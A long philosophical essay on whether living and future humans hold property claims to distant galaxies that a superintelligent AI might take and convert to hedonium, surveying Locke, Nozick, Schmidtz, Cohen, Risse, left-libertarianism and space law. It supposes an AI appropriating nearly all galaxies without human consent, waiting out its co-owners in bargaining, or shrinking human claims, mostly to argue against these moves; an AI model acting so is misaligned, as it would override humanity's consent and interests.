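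Some AI systems may work for no one. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses systems that can't be traced to an owner because of carelessness, deliberate concealment or unexpected behavior. It suggests that new custodians could acquire them by first possession, and proposes bounties for capturing them. If such an AI is a thing, it can't appropriate anything, so the galaxies it has rearranged would still belong to nobody. A successful captor might claim them under accession, the doctrine that ownership of one thing can extend to things connected with it. But nobody is likely to capture a superintelligence, and if hedonium consisted of persons, it couldn't be owned.

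If the AI is a person in the moral sense, it owns itself and its labor, so by Locke's argument it can acquire things as Ana can. Legal personhood is a separate question. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), there is little question that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and other states would probably recognize it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that corporations can already own property. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares ownerless AI agents to ships, which a court can arrest and hold liable when no responsible owner is available. Giving an AI this status would let its victims sue it, but wouldn't show that it owned its labor in Locke's sense, or how many galaxies its labor could entitle it to.

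### Two ways to leave enough

Locke's proviso, the condition that appropriators leave "enough, and as good" for others, is a more promising source of a human claim than labor or occupancy, because it protects people who haven't yet worked on or occupied anything. Locke says nobody can complain when another man takes a good drink from a river, since a whole river of the same water remains. But people who reach the galaxies late might find nothing left to claim.

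Strictly, an appropriator who violates the proviso only fails to gain a title, which leaves Ana with only a liberty to settle. For her to have a claim-right, the proviso must also forbid the AI to use up what it could not rightfully own. This extension seems fair. Locke says that a man who lets fruit rot in his possession has invaded his neighbor's share and is liable to punishment. And if an AI would wrong Ana by using a title to the galaxy to keep her out, because this leaves her too little, it is hard to see why it may keep her out by consuming the galaxy.

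On the strict reading of the proviso, everyone else must still be able to take as much and as good after each appropriation. Nozick defends a weaker version. He notes that an appropriation can deprive other people of the chance to acquire something themselves or of the free use of something they could use before, but his proviso covers only the lost use. An appropriation is legitimate if the people who can no longer use the thing don't end up worse off as a result, and the appropriator may compensate them to ensure this.

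Even this version limits what owners may do. Nozick says that nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, and that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway to leave. But he expects violations to be rare, because he thinks private property makes a society so productive that, short of a catastrophe, people will almost always be better off than they would have been without it.

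A superintelligence could easily satisfy Nozick's proviso. People now use distant galaxies for little besides observing them, so the AI could compensate them for losing that use with something modest, such as better medicine, and Bostrom's preserve would be more than enough.

How little compensation the AI can give Ana also depends on the baseline we compare her situation with. Suppose her life would be worth 100 without the AI, 1,000 with the AI's medicine and technology, and 1,500 if she also had a share of the galaxies. An AI that provides the medicine and technology but takes the galaxies leaves her at 1,000. She is 900 better off than if the AI had never existed, but 500 worse off than if it had helped her and left her share alone. Nozick admits that he has not settled the right baseline. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses the closest possible world in which the appropriator did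 not exist, which would let the AI count all its other good deeds as compensation. But it also restricts what owners may later do by waiving their claims, and concludes that nobody has ever managed to appropriate a natural resource.

It seems wrong to count benefits the AI would have provided anyway as compensation. A man who seized the only water hole could hardly justify it by having cured the travelers' malaria the year before. But correcting the baseline doesn't guarantee Ana the missing 500 on Nozick's view, because much of that loss may be a lost chance to acquire galaxies, which his proviso doesn't count.

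Another of Nozick's examples is more helpful to her. Someone finds a new substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease, and takes all of it. At first he deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's right to the substance, for example his right to bequeath it. He would similarly limit patents to roughly the time independent discovery would have taken.

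Some galaxies are so far away that only probes leaving very soon could reach them. If humans on their own would have set out too late, the AI deprives them of nothing by taking those galaxies. Human probes might eventually have reached nearer galaxies, perhaps a thousand years after the AI's. By analogy with the patent, the AI could justify a thousand years of exclusive use there. After that, it would have to let latecomers in, which it couldn't do if it had turned the whole galaxy into hedonium.

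### The last galaxy

The strict reading would leave humans much more, but it may forbid anyone from taking anything. Suppose there are ten galaxies and eleven people who each want one. The tenth person to take a galaxy would leave the eleventh with nothing, so the strict proviso forbids it. But then the ninth person would leave the tenth with no galaxy she may take, so the ninth may not take one either. The same reasoning rules out the eighth, and so on back to the first. Nozick presents this regress as an argument that if the proviso no longer holds, it could never have supported permanent property rights.

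Many philosophers have thought that the strict proviso can't be met, and Schmidtz collects their statements in *The Institution of Property*. Judith Thomson observes that there are only finitely many things in the world, so every taking leaves less for others. Jeremy Waldron argues that if appropriation required leaving enough for others, people facing scarcity could do nothing legitimate except starve. The regress would bind Ana as much as the AI, so humans couldn't use it to stop the AI from taking the galaxies without also barring themselves from taking them.

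Nozick avoids the regress by allowing people to lose the chance to acquire something as long as they can still use what remains. A farmer who can't get his own land might still graze his cow on the village common. This works for galaxies only if the AI leaves some open to everyone or compensates those who lose out, because people can't use a galaxy that has been turned into hedonium.

Schmidtz instead rejects the assumption that every taking leaves others with less. Taking land reduces the amount left to take, but landowners produce things that others can buy, so the total stock of things people can own grows. Latecomers get most of the benefits, though the first arrivals do much of the hard work. The settlers who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607 were among the first English people to claim land in North America. Two thirds of the original 104 died before their first winter, and even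 the poorest Americans now live decades longer than the settlers did.

Schmidtz also denies that leaving a resource unowned preserves it. Some fishermen in the Philippines and Tonga used bleach or dynamite, which killed the coral along with the fish. A fisherman who held back couldn't save the reef for his children, because others could still dynamite it. To save the reef, somebody had to gain the right to keep others out. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource becomes scarce, the proviso can require people to appropriate it.

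This second argument applies well to distant galaxies. The expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy, so there would be less to divide if everyone waited for all of humanity to agree on a division. A duty to latecomers might therefore require the AI to send probes early, before the galaxies are out of reach or someone less scrupulous takes them.

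The Jamestown argument applies much less well here. Nobody can make more galaxies, and a galaxy of hedonium billions of light-years away would produce almost nothing that latecomers could buy. The AI could develop medicine and technology for them with resources much closer to home. Locke argues that a farmer who gets more from ten enclosed acres than from a hundred wild ones in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. This is plausible if the farmer is satisfied with the produce of ten acres, but an AI that always has a use for more would farm all hundred.

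Schmidtz's example of a turtle farm suggests how the AI might do better. In 1968, by some estimates, only three to five thousand Atlantic green turtles remained in the wild. A group of entrepreneurs and scientists in the Cayman Islands began breeding them, and at its peak their farm was raising more than a hundred thousand and releasing 1% of its hatchlings. They took turtles out of the commons and ended up with more of them. The AI couldn't make more galaxies, but it could secure galaxies that humans would otherwise lose and hold them for latecomers. Turning all the galaxies into hedonium would be much more like fishing with dynamite to those latecomers. A utilitarian might answer that the pleasure was worth it, but the proviso is about what the AI leaves for others, however much pleasure it creates.

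Schmidtz compares appropriation to a game in which a move may look arbitrary, or even unconscionable, and still be acceptable because the game as a whole makes people better off. He doesn't claim that each act of appropriation is justified by itself. No such system of rules exists yet for galaxies. An AI that took nearly all of them couldn't defend itself by pointing to rules that also benefited the losers, unless it had first helped to create some.

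For a fixed stock of galaxies, the regress still threatens the strict proviso. Deciding in advance how much each person may take could avoid it. With ten galaxies and eleven people, everyone could take ten elevenths of a galaxy, and the last person would find as much as the first. In *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso* (2012), the philosopher Helga Varden interprets the proviso as an attempt to specify such fair shares of the Earth's resources, but argues that Lockeans haven't shown how to apply it without undermining one of their theory's guiding intuitions. Under fixed shares, Ana would be owed ten elevenths of a galaxy even if she never built a probe, and Locke's argument from labor can't explain why.

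## Fair shares of resources nobody made

If natural resources belonged to everyone from the start, even someone who never built a probe would have a claim to part of a galaxy. Some philosophers think the Earth's resources did belong to everyone. They think people own themselves and their work, but that the first to arrive can't simply keep the land, water and minerals.

Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, illustrates the difference between people and things with an imagined lottery. Suppose eye transplants were easy, and the state made the lottery's losers give an eye to people who would otherwise be blind. Sighted people have good eyes by luck, and a blind person needs one eye at least as much as a sighted person needs two. Yet even many people who favor equality hesitate to approve, because people's eyes seem to belong to them. Nobody has a similar tie to a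 field or a seam of coal. Cohen finds it plausible that no one has a greater right than anyone else to natural resources that nobody has worked on.

If so, an AI has no greater right than Ana to an untouched galaxy. But this doesn't give Ana a share, because the two would also be equal if neither had any right to it. Hart's two walkers had equal rights to the ten-dollar bill, and the slower one got nothing. Left-libertarians, who believe that people fully own themselves and that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way, need a further reason to give everyone a share. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, hold the second belief as a separate principle rather than trying to derive it from the first. They think it suits things that have no moral standing and that nobody created. Someone who thinks that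 unmade things belong to nobody until someone takes them can reject the principle without contradiction.

Philosophers who accept that resources nobody made belong to everyone still disagree about what that involves, and how much an AI would owe depends greatly on the answer.

### An equal share of the value

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner would let anyone take an unowned resource without asking, as long as they pay everyone else a per-person share of its competitive value, roughly the price it would fetch on an open market. Spitz (2006), in *Left-wing libertarianism*, illustrates the payment with a bench in a public garden. You may sit down without permission, but you owe other people a fee because they can't exercise their equal right to the bench while you're on it. Because new people keep being born, Spitz thinks the fee has to be a continuing rent. An AI that turned a galaxy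 into hedonium would occupy it permanently. If that galaxy lost all contact with Earth, the AI could no longer send rent, so it would have to pay in advance.

If eight billion people equally divide a reachable universe of a hundred billion equally valuable galaxies, each person's share is about twelve galaxies. An AI that counted as one more claimant would get the same share. It could take the rest only by compensating the other claimants, and that compensation would have to be worth almost as much as the entire reachable universe.

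But Ana could only demand the price of her twelve galaxies, not stop the AI from taking them. This claim is weaker than the right against preemption in the first premise, but it might have much the same effect, since the AI may own nothing else valuable enough to pay with.

The price is hard to determine. If only one AI can reach a galaxy, nobody bids against it and the competitive price may be close to zero, but a second AI able to reach the same galaxy might make the price huge. Yet it is hard to believe that what the first AI owes Ana depends on whether it has a rival. Steiner's defenders could instead imagine a market in which anyone may hire probes, so that the price depends on how much people want distant galaxies. If people had little use for more than one, they would sell the others cheaply, and the AI could buy nearly everything without treating anyone unfairly.

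### An equal chance of a good life

Equal shares of resources can still leave people with very unequal lives. Cohen points out that if everyone started with the same means of production, differences in talent, luck and willingness to take risks would eventually allow some people to hire others. A person with a severe disability may also need far more resources than other people to live equally well.

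Otsuka (2003), in *Self-Ownership and Equality*, therefore reads Locke's proviso as a demand for equal opportunity for welfare. You may take only as much as leaves everyone else with an equally valuable chance of a good life. Someone who can't work might receive enough land to live on the rent, while people who can work receive less land and keep what they earn. Nobody has to work for anyone else, so Otsuka thinks the rule is compatible with a robust right of self-ownership in a wide range of circumstances.

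A utilitarian would favor beings, such as digital minds, that turn resources into well-being efficiently, whereas Otsuka's rule gives each of them less because they need less to live equally well. Suppose a digital person needs a thousandth of the resources a human needs. If there were eight billion of each, humans would get about 99.9% of the galaxies. If digital people outnumbered humans by a thousand to one, humans would still get half.

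A critic in the Mises Review objects that nobody could then claim a better chance of happiness than a blind quadriplegic with a morose disposition, who would have to receive property until he was, as far as possible, as happy as everyone else. With a hundred billion galaxies to distribute, these transfers could continue for a very long time. Strict equality has another problem if human well-being has a ceiling that no number of galaxies can raise. Digital minds wouldn't be allowed to rise above that ceiling either, so most of the universe might go unused without making any human better off.

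Otsuka could avoid this waste with a rule that Vallentyne and his coauthors also count as egalitarian. It first makes the worst-off as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Once humans had reached their ceiling, everyone else could use what was left. The human share would then be however many galaxies it took to reach that ceiling, which might be one galaxy or fifty billion.

### Enough for basic needs

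The political philosopher Mathias Risse, who has questioned whether left-libertarianism has coherent foundations, gives people a much smaller claim. In *On Global Justice* (2012), he argues that humanity collectively owns the Earth because everyone needs its resources and spaces to live, it matters morally that people can meet their basic needs, and no human made the Earth. He thinks these reasons support only common ownership, which entitles each co-owner to an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs from the shared resources, but not to an equal share of the world's oil.

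Like any claim based on need, Risse's principle would require little of a superintelligence. It would give humans a right to something like Bostrom's preserve, but the AI could do as it liked with the other hundred billion galaxies.

Most co-owners can claim more than they need. If two sisters inherit a vineyard, the one who already earns a good living still owns half of it. Risse could answer that a will gives each sister her half, whereas no will gives humanity the Earth's resources, and people are connected to those resources by their need for them. This answer is reasonable, but it bases people's claims almost entirely on need, and the fact that nobody made the resources then only rules out a rival claim by a maker.

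One of Risse's own examples counts against reserving galaxies that humans don't use. In a 2008 essay on immigration, he imagines that the US population shrinks to two people, who can keep everyone else out with sophisticated surveillance. He thinks they should admit immigrants, because they use so little of what they control. Humans who kept fifty billion galaxies empty while digital people had nowhere to live might be in the same position as the two Americans.

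### Able, Infirm and the power of a veto

Joint ownership gives each person the strongest claim. Nobody may use a jointly owned resource without the consent of the co-owners, and the strictest version requires all of them to agree. This view is appealing because if the galaxies belong to everyone equally, no one should be able to decide alone what happens to them, and Ana shouldn't have to accept whatever compensation the AI considers fair.

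In Part II of *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Cohen shows how much bargaining power a veto can give. Two people, Able and Infirm, each own themselves and jointly own everything else. Infirm can produce nothing. Suppose Able could farm enough for both of them with plenty to spare. He may not use the land without Infirm's consent, and if they never agree, both will starve. Each needs the other's cooperation, so Cohen concludes that Able's talent gives him no advantage in the bargaining. How they divide the surplus may depend on their preferences, such as how much each fears failing to agree, but doing all the work doesn't earn Able a larger share.

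Now suppose humans jointly own the cosmos and an AI is the only one able to use it. Humanity is Infirm, and contributes nothing except permission. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, compared with having no deal. Assume that humans keep the Milky Way whatever happens, that the AI gets no other galaxies without a deal, and that it values them in proportion to their number. The human share then depends on how much humans value additional galaxies:

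| How the value of galaxies to humans grows | Human share of the other hundred billion |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | 50% |
| With the square root of their number | About 33% |
| With the logarithm of their number, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount | About 4%, or four billion galaxies |

Humanity is a weak bargainer because it is easy to satisfy and so has less to gain by holding out for more. Even so, in the last case it gets billions of galaxies by having a veto, without doing any work.

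These figures treat humanity as one party. If each of eight billion people held a separate veto and valued each additional galaxy equally, the same formula would give each person and the AI an equal share, about twelve galaxies. Joint ownership could therefore give humans half the universe if they bargain as one party, or practically all of it if they bargain separately.

Cohen had to stipulate that Able would die no later than Infirm if nobody farmed, since otherwise Able could become the sole owner by waiting for Infirm to die. An AI wouldn't age, so it might try to outlast its co-owners. But people have descendants who could replace them as co-owners. Delay also puts more galaxies out of reach as space expands, so an AI that wants every galaxy has more to lose from a long negotiation than people who want only a few.

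Cohen used Able and Infirm to test Nozick's claim that people who own themselves may end up with very unequal possessions, not to recommend joint ownership. *Self- and world-ownership* (1998) defends the example against three libertarian critics, arguing that they misunderstood its role and were wrong to think that the initial ownership of the world matters for resolving disputes in political philosophy. Nobody could discover by observation that humans jointly own the galaxies, so the veto needs a moral argument before anyone can bargain with it.

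Cohen's main objection to joint ownership is that it makes self-ownership worthless, because people can do almost nothing without using some part of the external world. If Able needs permission even to stand on the ground, owning his legs gives him little freedom to use them. This objection is powerful against joint ownership of the Earth but weaker against joint ownership of distant galaxies. The AI and Ana can both think, work and move around without using another galaxy, so a veto over those galaxies would leave their ordinary freedom intact.

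Deadlock is still possible, since any one of eight billion people could refuse. Vallentyne and colleagues mention majority approval as an alternative to unanimity. That would solve this problem, but a majority could then sell the galaxies over Ana's objections.

### From a shared planet to distant galaxies

All four views were originally about the Earth, and some of the reasons for them are weaker elsewhere. A person born today arrives on a planet where other people or states already control nearly all the land. She didn't choose to be there, she can't leave, and she will die unless someone lets her use some of that land. The first owners' heirs therefore owe her an explanation. Spitz similarly describes Steiner's fund as a way to give people who arrive in a fully occupied world their share of its value.

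Nobody depends on a distant galaxy in this way. If an AI converts one, Ana can still live a long life on Earth without trespassing. Vallentyne and colleagues note that self-ownership modestly limits appropriation even without an egalitarian principle, because no one may appropriate the space that other people involuntarily occupy. This limit protects Ana's place on Earth but gives her no claim to a galaxy where no human has ever been.

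Risse's argument from need justifies only a little more expansion. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so people will need to live somewhere else. The Milky Way has more than enough stars for this, some of which will shine for trillions of years. Need might eventually entitle humans to move, but it would hardly entitle them to a second galaxy unless their population became enormous.

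The argument that nobody made the resources applies to every galaxy within reach, but it applies equally to every possible claimant. If being born near a resource is irrelevant, a digital person or an alien civilization that could reach the same galaxy would have as good a claim to it as Ana. This is a problem for anyone defending a large human claim, because the special connection that birth and dependence give humans to the Earth doesn't extend to the galaxies, and the argument that does extend to them doesn't favor humans.

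The claim may still survive in some form. Suppose Ana and Ben grow up on an island with plenty of food for both, and they can see a larger, uninhabited island on the horizon. Ben builds a boat, rows over and cuts down every tree before Ana has finished building her own boat. Ana doesn't need the trees and wasn't born among them, but she still seems to have a fair complaint, especially since she was planning to go. So people may have a claim to something they don't need and weren't born near. Ana's complaint seems much weaker if she could never have crossed the water, or if Ben took half the trees and left her the rest.

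This example supports some share for people who could have made the journey, and equal division is a natural way to set its size. It gives weaker support to a veto, since few people would think Ben had to stay off the island until Ana agreed to let him go there. It also leaves open whether humans who could reach distant galaxies only with the AI's help are like Ana with her unfinished boat, or like someone who could never have crossed.

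### What space law does and does not give humanity

Existing law supports Ana less than its language suggests. Under Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, however poor or scientifically undeveloped, and all states are free to do so without discrimination. The article's phrase "province of all mankind" describes exploration and use, so it doesn't make humans co-owners of the stars. Article II prohibits national appropriation of space by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation.

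In Hohfeld's terms, Article I mainly gives states a liberty to use space, and Article II denies them a power to make it their own. Neither gives Ana a claim-right that someone leave a galaxy for her, so an AI could respect a ban on owning galaxies and still use them up.

Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) nevertheless sees the treaty as the legal basis of a commons, and says companies and wealthy countries are now trying to privatize it. Governments use similar language, though their terms suggest different rules. The European Union calls space a "global commons", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. The statement in Xinhua's *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026) calls it "the shared domain of all humanity" and asks for equitable access for all states. Egypt's representative calls it "a common heritage for humankind" in the United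 Nations' *We Are, We Were and We Will Remain Cooperative*. Anyone may use a commons, while a common heritage usually implies that those who profit from it should share the profits.

The Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty, declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It commits its parties to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. That regime is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for the countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. This comes closer than anything else in space law to a fair share for people who stay at home, but it does not require equal shares, and few countries accepted it. The agreement had 17 parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China had never joined. It also covers only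 the solar system.

Several countries have moved the other way. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* (Israel) considers the act less important for its substance than as a sign of change in who makes space law and how. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed extraction laws too, which *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities* (Pavlova and Klyuchnikova) compares with the ban on national appropriation. *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* (Mak) includes Italy's space law of June 2025 in the same movement.

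Supporters of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. Critics reply that Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use", and that taking ice from the Moon is a use. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* reports that states and experts still disagree sharply about whether space mining is legal. The comparison with fishing would not apply to an AI that converted whole galaxies, because it would take the territory itself as well as the resources in it.

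The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, favor mining. Their signatories affirm that extracting space resources does not inherently amount to national appropriation. NASA (2026) reported in September that nearly two-thirds of the countries that had signed the Outer Space Treaty had also signed the Accords. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October, according to NASA.

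The United Nations has not settled the dispute. A working group of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting nonbinding principles for space resources. Its October 2025 draft separated points of broad agreement among members from disputed proposals. One disputed clause, quoted in Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), would adopt the Accords' position on extracting resources, and optional wording in square brackets would extend the clause to using them.

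In April 2026, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group's chair, Steven Freeland, reported plans to hold up to six more meetings and reach a consensus by 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes the consolidated draft that followed in September, for which Freeland selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives. Member states can still revise the draft before the subcommittee meets again in April 2027.

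How much all this counts as moral evidence depends on why states agreed to it. The Outer Space Treaty deserves some weight because in early 1967 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew which of them would reach the Moon first, so both had reason to accept a rule they could live with if they lost. People often judge fairness better when they don't know whether they will win. Support for extraction laws is weaker evidence of what is fair, because it grew after some countries and companies could expect to profit from them. The same caution applies to poorer countries' support for sharing the proceeds, since they would gain from it.

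States gave up little when they agreed to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, because nobody could yet exploit the Moon, and no one negotiated over anything as large as a galaxy. They agreed that no state could own the Moon, which doesn't imply that every person owns a share of it.

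## Who holds the claim: living people, future people and other minds

One galaxy would meet the needs of everyone now alive. Humans could reserve most of the reachable universe on grounds of need only by counting people who haven't been born yet, and there could be an enormous number of them. Dividing the reachable universe equally among living people would give them much more than they need, about twelve galaxies each, but only if AIs and other minds don't get shares.

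### People who don't exist yet

Suppose Mira, a descendant of Ana's, will be born in a thousand years and want to settle a galaxy. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argues in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that people like Mira can have rights against those alive today. He thinks only beings with interests can have rights, because a right protects something for its holder's own sake. A redwood has no interests, so laws protecting redwoods serve the people who enjoy them. But whoever lives here in five hundred years will have an interest in living space, fertile soil and fresh air, and people can damage those interests now. Nobody knows who these future people will be, but Feinberg thinks that doesn't matter. If we see shadowy human figures in the distance, it is wrong to throw bombs at them even if we can't tell who or how many they are.

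Feinberg calls these rights contingent, because they depend on the holder coming to exist. He compares them to the property rights of an unborn child, which take full effect at birth and lapse if the child dies before then. The AI may therefore owe Mira something now if she is going to exist, but it has no duty to bring her into existence.

The law also limits how long people can tie up property for the unborn. Feinberg quotes a legal textbook saying that nobody may order a fortune to accumulate for a hundred years and then go to his descendants, because this would keep too much from the living. Galaxies held for people born a million years from now would stay out of use for far longer.

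Hillel Steiner, who would give everyone an equal share of the value of natural resources, denies that future people have rights against anyone alive today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that he accepts the choice theory of rights, under which a person has a right only if they can insist on someone else's duty or waive it. Future people can't yet do either, and by the time they can, everyone alive today would normally be dead.

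A superintelligence, however, could still be running when Mira is born, and she could then demand her share from it directly. But by then the AI might already have turned her galaxy into hedonium. Steiner could say that the AI had no duty to Mira when it took the galaxy, and that it can't have a duty to return the galaxy now that it no longer exists.

The fact that future people don't exist yet seems a poor reason for an AI to ignore their claims. If a man buries a bomb under a school, timed to explode in a hundred years, he wrongs the pupils it kills, although none of them was alive when he buried it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point, that future people will have rights because of the interests they have then, and what people do now can damage those interests. Interest theorists of rights can easily accept this. A strict choice theorist would have to say that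 the bomber did something terrible but violated no one's rights when he buried the bomb.

### If the AI had chosen differently, Mira would not exist

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty, the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so anything that changes who meets whom, or when they conceive, also changes who is born. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, a student exchange program, may have led to more than a million births since 1987. Most of those people would probably not exist if their parents had stayed home. An AI's decision about the galaxies would disturb human lives far more than a student exchange, and after a few centuries everyone alive would owe their existence to it.

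Suppose the AI takes every galaxy except the Milky Way, where Mira is born and lives a long, happy life. If it had left the other galaxies alone, history would have gone differently and Mira would never have been born. On Parfit's account, you harm someone only if you make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the AI hasn't harmed Mira. Herstein (2012) points out that this argument seems to leave future people without rights on both the choice and interest theories of rights, though he explores two kinds of interest that might still give them some.

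One of these involves a threshold. Perhaps you also harm people by bringing them into existence below some level of well-being that you owe them, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Whether Mira is harmed then depends on what that level is. If the AI owes people only enough for their basic needs, Mira has that in the Milky Way and can't complain. If it owes them an equal share of all the galaxies, she has far too little. The threshold account can therefore protect Mira's fair share only if there is some other reason to think she has a right to it.

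The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a combined account, on which an act can harm people either by leaving them below the threshold or by making them worse off than they would have been. Under the second condition, stealing a rich man's convertible harms him even though he is still rich. This account favors people who are already alive. Ana exists whatever the AI decides, so she can object to losing a galaxy however much she has left, whereas Mira can object only if she ends up below the threshold.

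Another answer is that people can violate rights without making anyone worse off. FitzPatrick, in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, argues that the rights of future people can bind us despite the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman leaves money in trust for any grandchildren she may have, and the trustee steals it. The scandal drives her son to another town, where he meets someone and has a daughter. The girl wouldn't exist without the theft, yet the trustee surely owes her the money.

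The non-identity problem therefore doesn't rule out Mira's claim. But the trustee owes the girl money because her grandmother had already set it aside for her. For Mira to be in the same position, part of the universe must already belong to whoever comes later. Some theories of joint ownership imply this, but the theories that favor the first arrival don't.

### The AI decides how many people there will be

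The AI's allocation affects both how many people will ever live and who they are. Feinberg imagines that everyone on Earth joins an ascetic religion and agrees to have no more children. He would consider the end of the species a tragedy, but he thinks it would violate nobody's rights, because the people who might have complained would never exist.

The same reasoning undermines an argument from the needs of future people. The AI can't use the number of future people to work out how much space to leave, because that number depends on how much it leaves. Suppose a galaxy can support a trillion people at a time, and humans eventually fill all the space they have. If the AI leaves them one galaxy, a trillion people will live there with enough room. If it leaves a billion galaxies, a billion trillion people will live in them and need every one. Whatever the AI leaves will be enough, because the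 people it leaves no room for will never exist to be wronged.

One could reply that a smaller human future is a loss to the world even if it wrongs nobody. Many philosophers think duties to the future rest at least partly on impersonal reasons like this. But the AI would have to weigh this loss against the value of the hedonium it could make instead. If pleasure per unit of resources is what matters, the hedonium would be worth more.

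The circularity is less of a problem for equal shares. If the galaxies belong equally to all humans and to nobody else, humans own all of them, however many humans there are. The number of people matters when their claim rests on need, or when they have to share with other claimants.

It also matters how the AI keeps the population small. Feinberg's last generation freely chose not to have children, but an AI that sterilized people to reduce their claims would wrong the would-be parents, who already exist. Leaving people only one galaxy is different, because they could still have as many children as that galaxy has room for.

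Gheaus argues for protecting future generations without relying on the rights of the unborn. In this argument, adults owe living children enough resources to raise children of their own and give them the same opportunity. Because this chain has no natural end, Gheaus concludes that adults must leave enough for indefinitely many generations. A superintelligence might owe the same to the children alive when it takes control.

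This avoids the circularity, but it justifies a long human future rather than a large one. A child can grow up to be a parent without the population growing, and a stable population of eight billion would never have to leave the Milky Way. Gheaus herself expects the duty to affect how much people may consume and procreate.

### Humanity as a continuing group

Perhaps the claim belongs to humanity itself, whoever its members turn out to be. If a powerful country seizes the uninhabited half of a small neighbor, the neighbor is wronged even if its population stays small and the people who would have lived there are never born. It still has a complaint after everyone who witnessed the seizure has died.

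Feinberg thinks that some groups can have rights but species can't. An individual elephant can have rights, but the species can't because it has no beliefs or desires. States and churches can own things and make agreements because they have rules and officials who act in their name. Humanity currently looks more like a species than a state, as nobody has the authority to accept or refuse a galaxy on everyone's behalf. People could create such an office, but this would only partly solve the problem, because in Feinberg's view a state's interests are ultimately those of its individual members. If humanity's members are the people now alive, the group claim is just their individual claims added together. If they include everyone who will ever live, the AI can again change the claim by changing how many people are born.

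A defender could reject Feinberg's view and say that a group's interests go beyond those of its members. The example of the small country seems to support this, but that country already owned the land it lost, whereas humanity has never owned another galaxy. Humanity would first need a right to a share, and it's hard to say how large a share one group should get.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest minimum shares for individuals and for existing humanity as a group. Each person would get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Existing humanity would control a significant fraction, such as 10%, and spread it widely. If the accessible universe has a hundred billion galaxies, the individual minimums for eight billion people total 800,000 galaxies,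 or 0.0008%. The group's 10% would be ten billion galaxies, 12,500 times as many. They consider the case for the group's share weaker than that for the individual minimum, and they don't derive either figure from a theory of property.

If the group continues through time, it presumably also includes past members. Bostrom and Shulman consider it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, for example by having their wishes carried out. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom puts the living at roughly 5% of all the humans who have ever existed, so treating the dead equally would leave the living with about a twentieth of humanity's share. Feinberg also thinks the dead can have claims, because some interests outlast their owners, such as an interest in who inherits their money. But he doesn't think such interests last forever. Hardly anyone who died before the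 twentieth century could have had a wish about other galaxies, because astronomers hadn't yet shown that there were any.

### Living long enough to use the galaxies

Ana's claim avoids both the non-identity problem and the circularity, because she is alive before the AI decides anything. But most galaxies are so far away that she would normally be dead millions of years before a probe reached them, so it's unclear what interest she could have in them.

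A superintelligence could change this by extending her life. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could give people extreme longevity and, if they became uploads (minds running on computers), speed up their thinking by orders of magnitude. A mind running a thousand times faster would have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. In their earlier paper on digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom point out that a faster mind needs more hardware, so people who already exist could benefit from far more resources than they can now. The hardware needed would at first rise nearly in proportion to the speed, then more steeply as the mind approached the limits of technology.

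Even so, one person would find it hard to use up a star. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If Ana's mind used that much power at normal speed, and proportionally more at higher speeds, the energy the Sun emits over its lifetime could run it a million times faster than normal for around 10²⁹ years. She would have a use for whole galaxies only if she wanted an even longer life or grew into a vastly larger mind. Life extension therefore means that the claim has holders who will be alive to exercise it, but it doesn't show that they need most of the universe. Equal shares would give Ana her twelve galaxies whether or not she could use them.

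The AI could object that Ana's claim to galaxies depends on a long life that only the AI can give her. If it let everyone die naturally, the living claimants would be gone in little more than a century. But avoiding their claims is not a good reason for a superintelligence to let billions of people die when it could save them using few resources.

An upload of Ana might not still be Ana. Bostrom and Shulman think a human could survive as a faithful emulation, much as people survive a coma. If they are wrong, the upload would be a new person who has Ana's memories and could at best be her heir.

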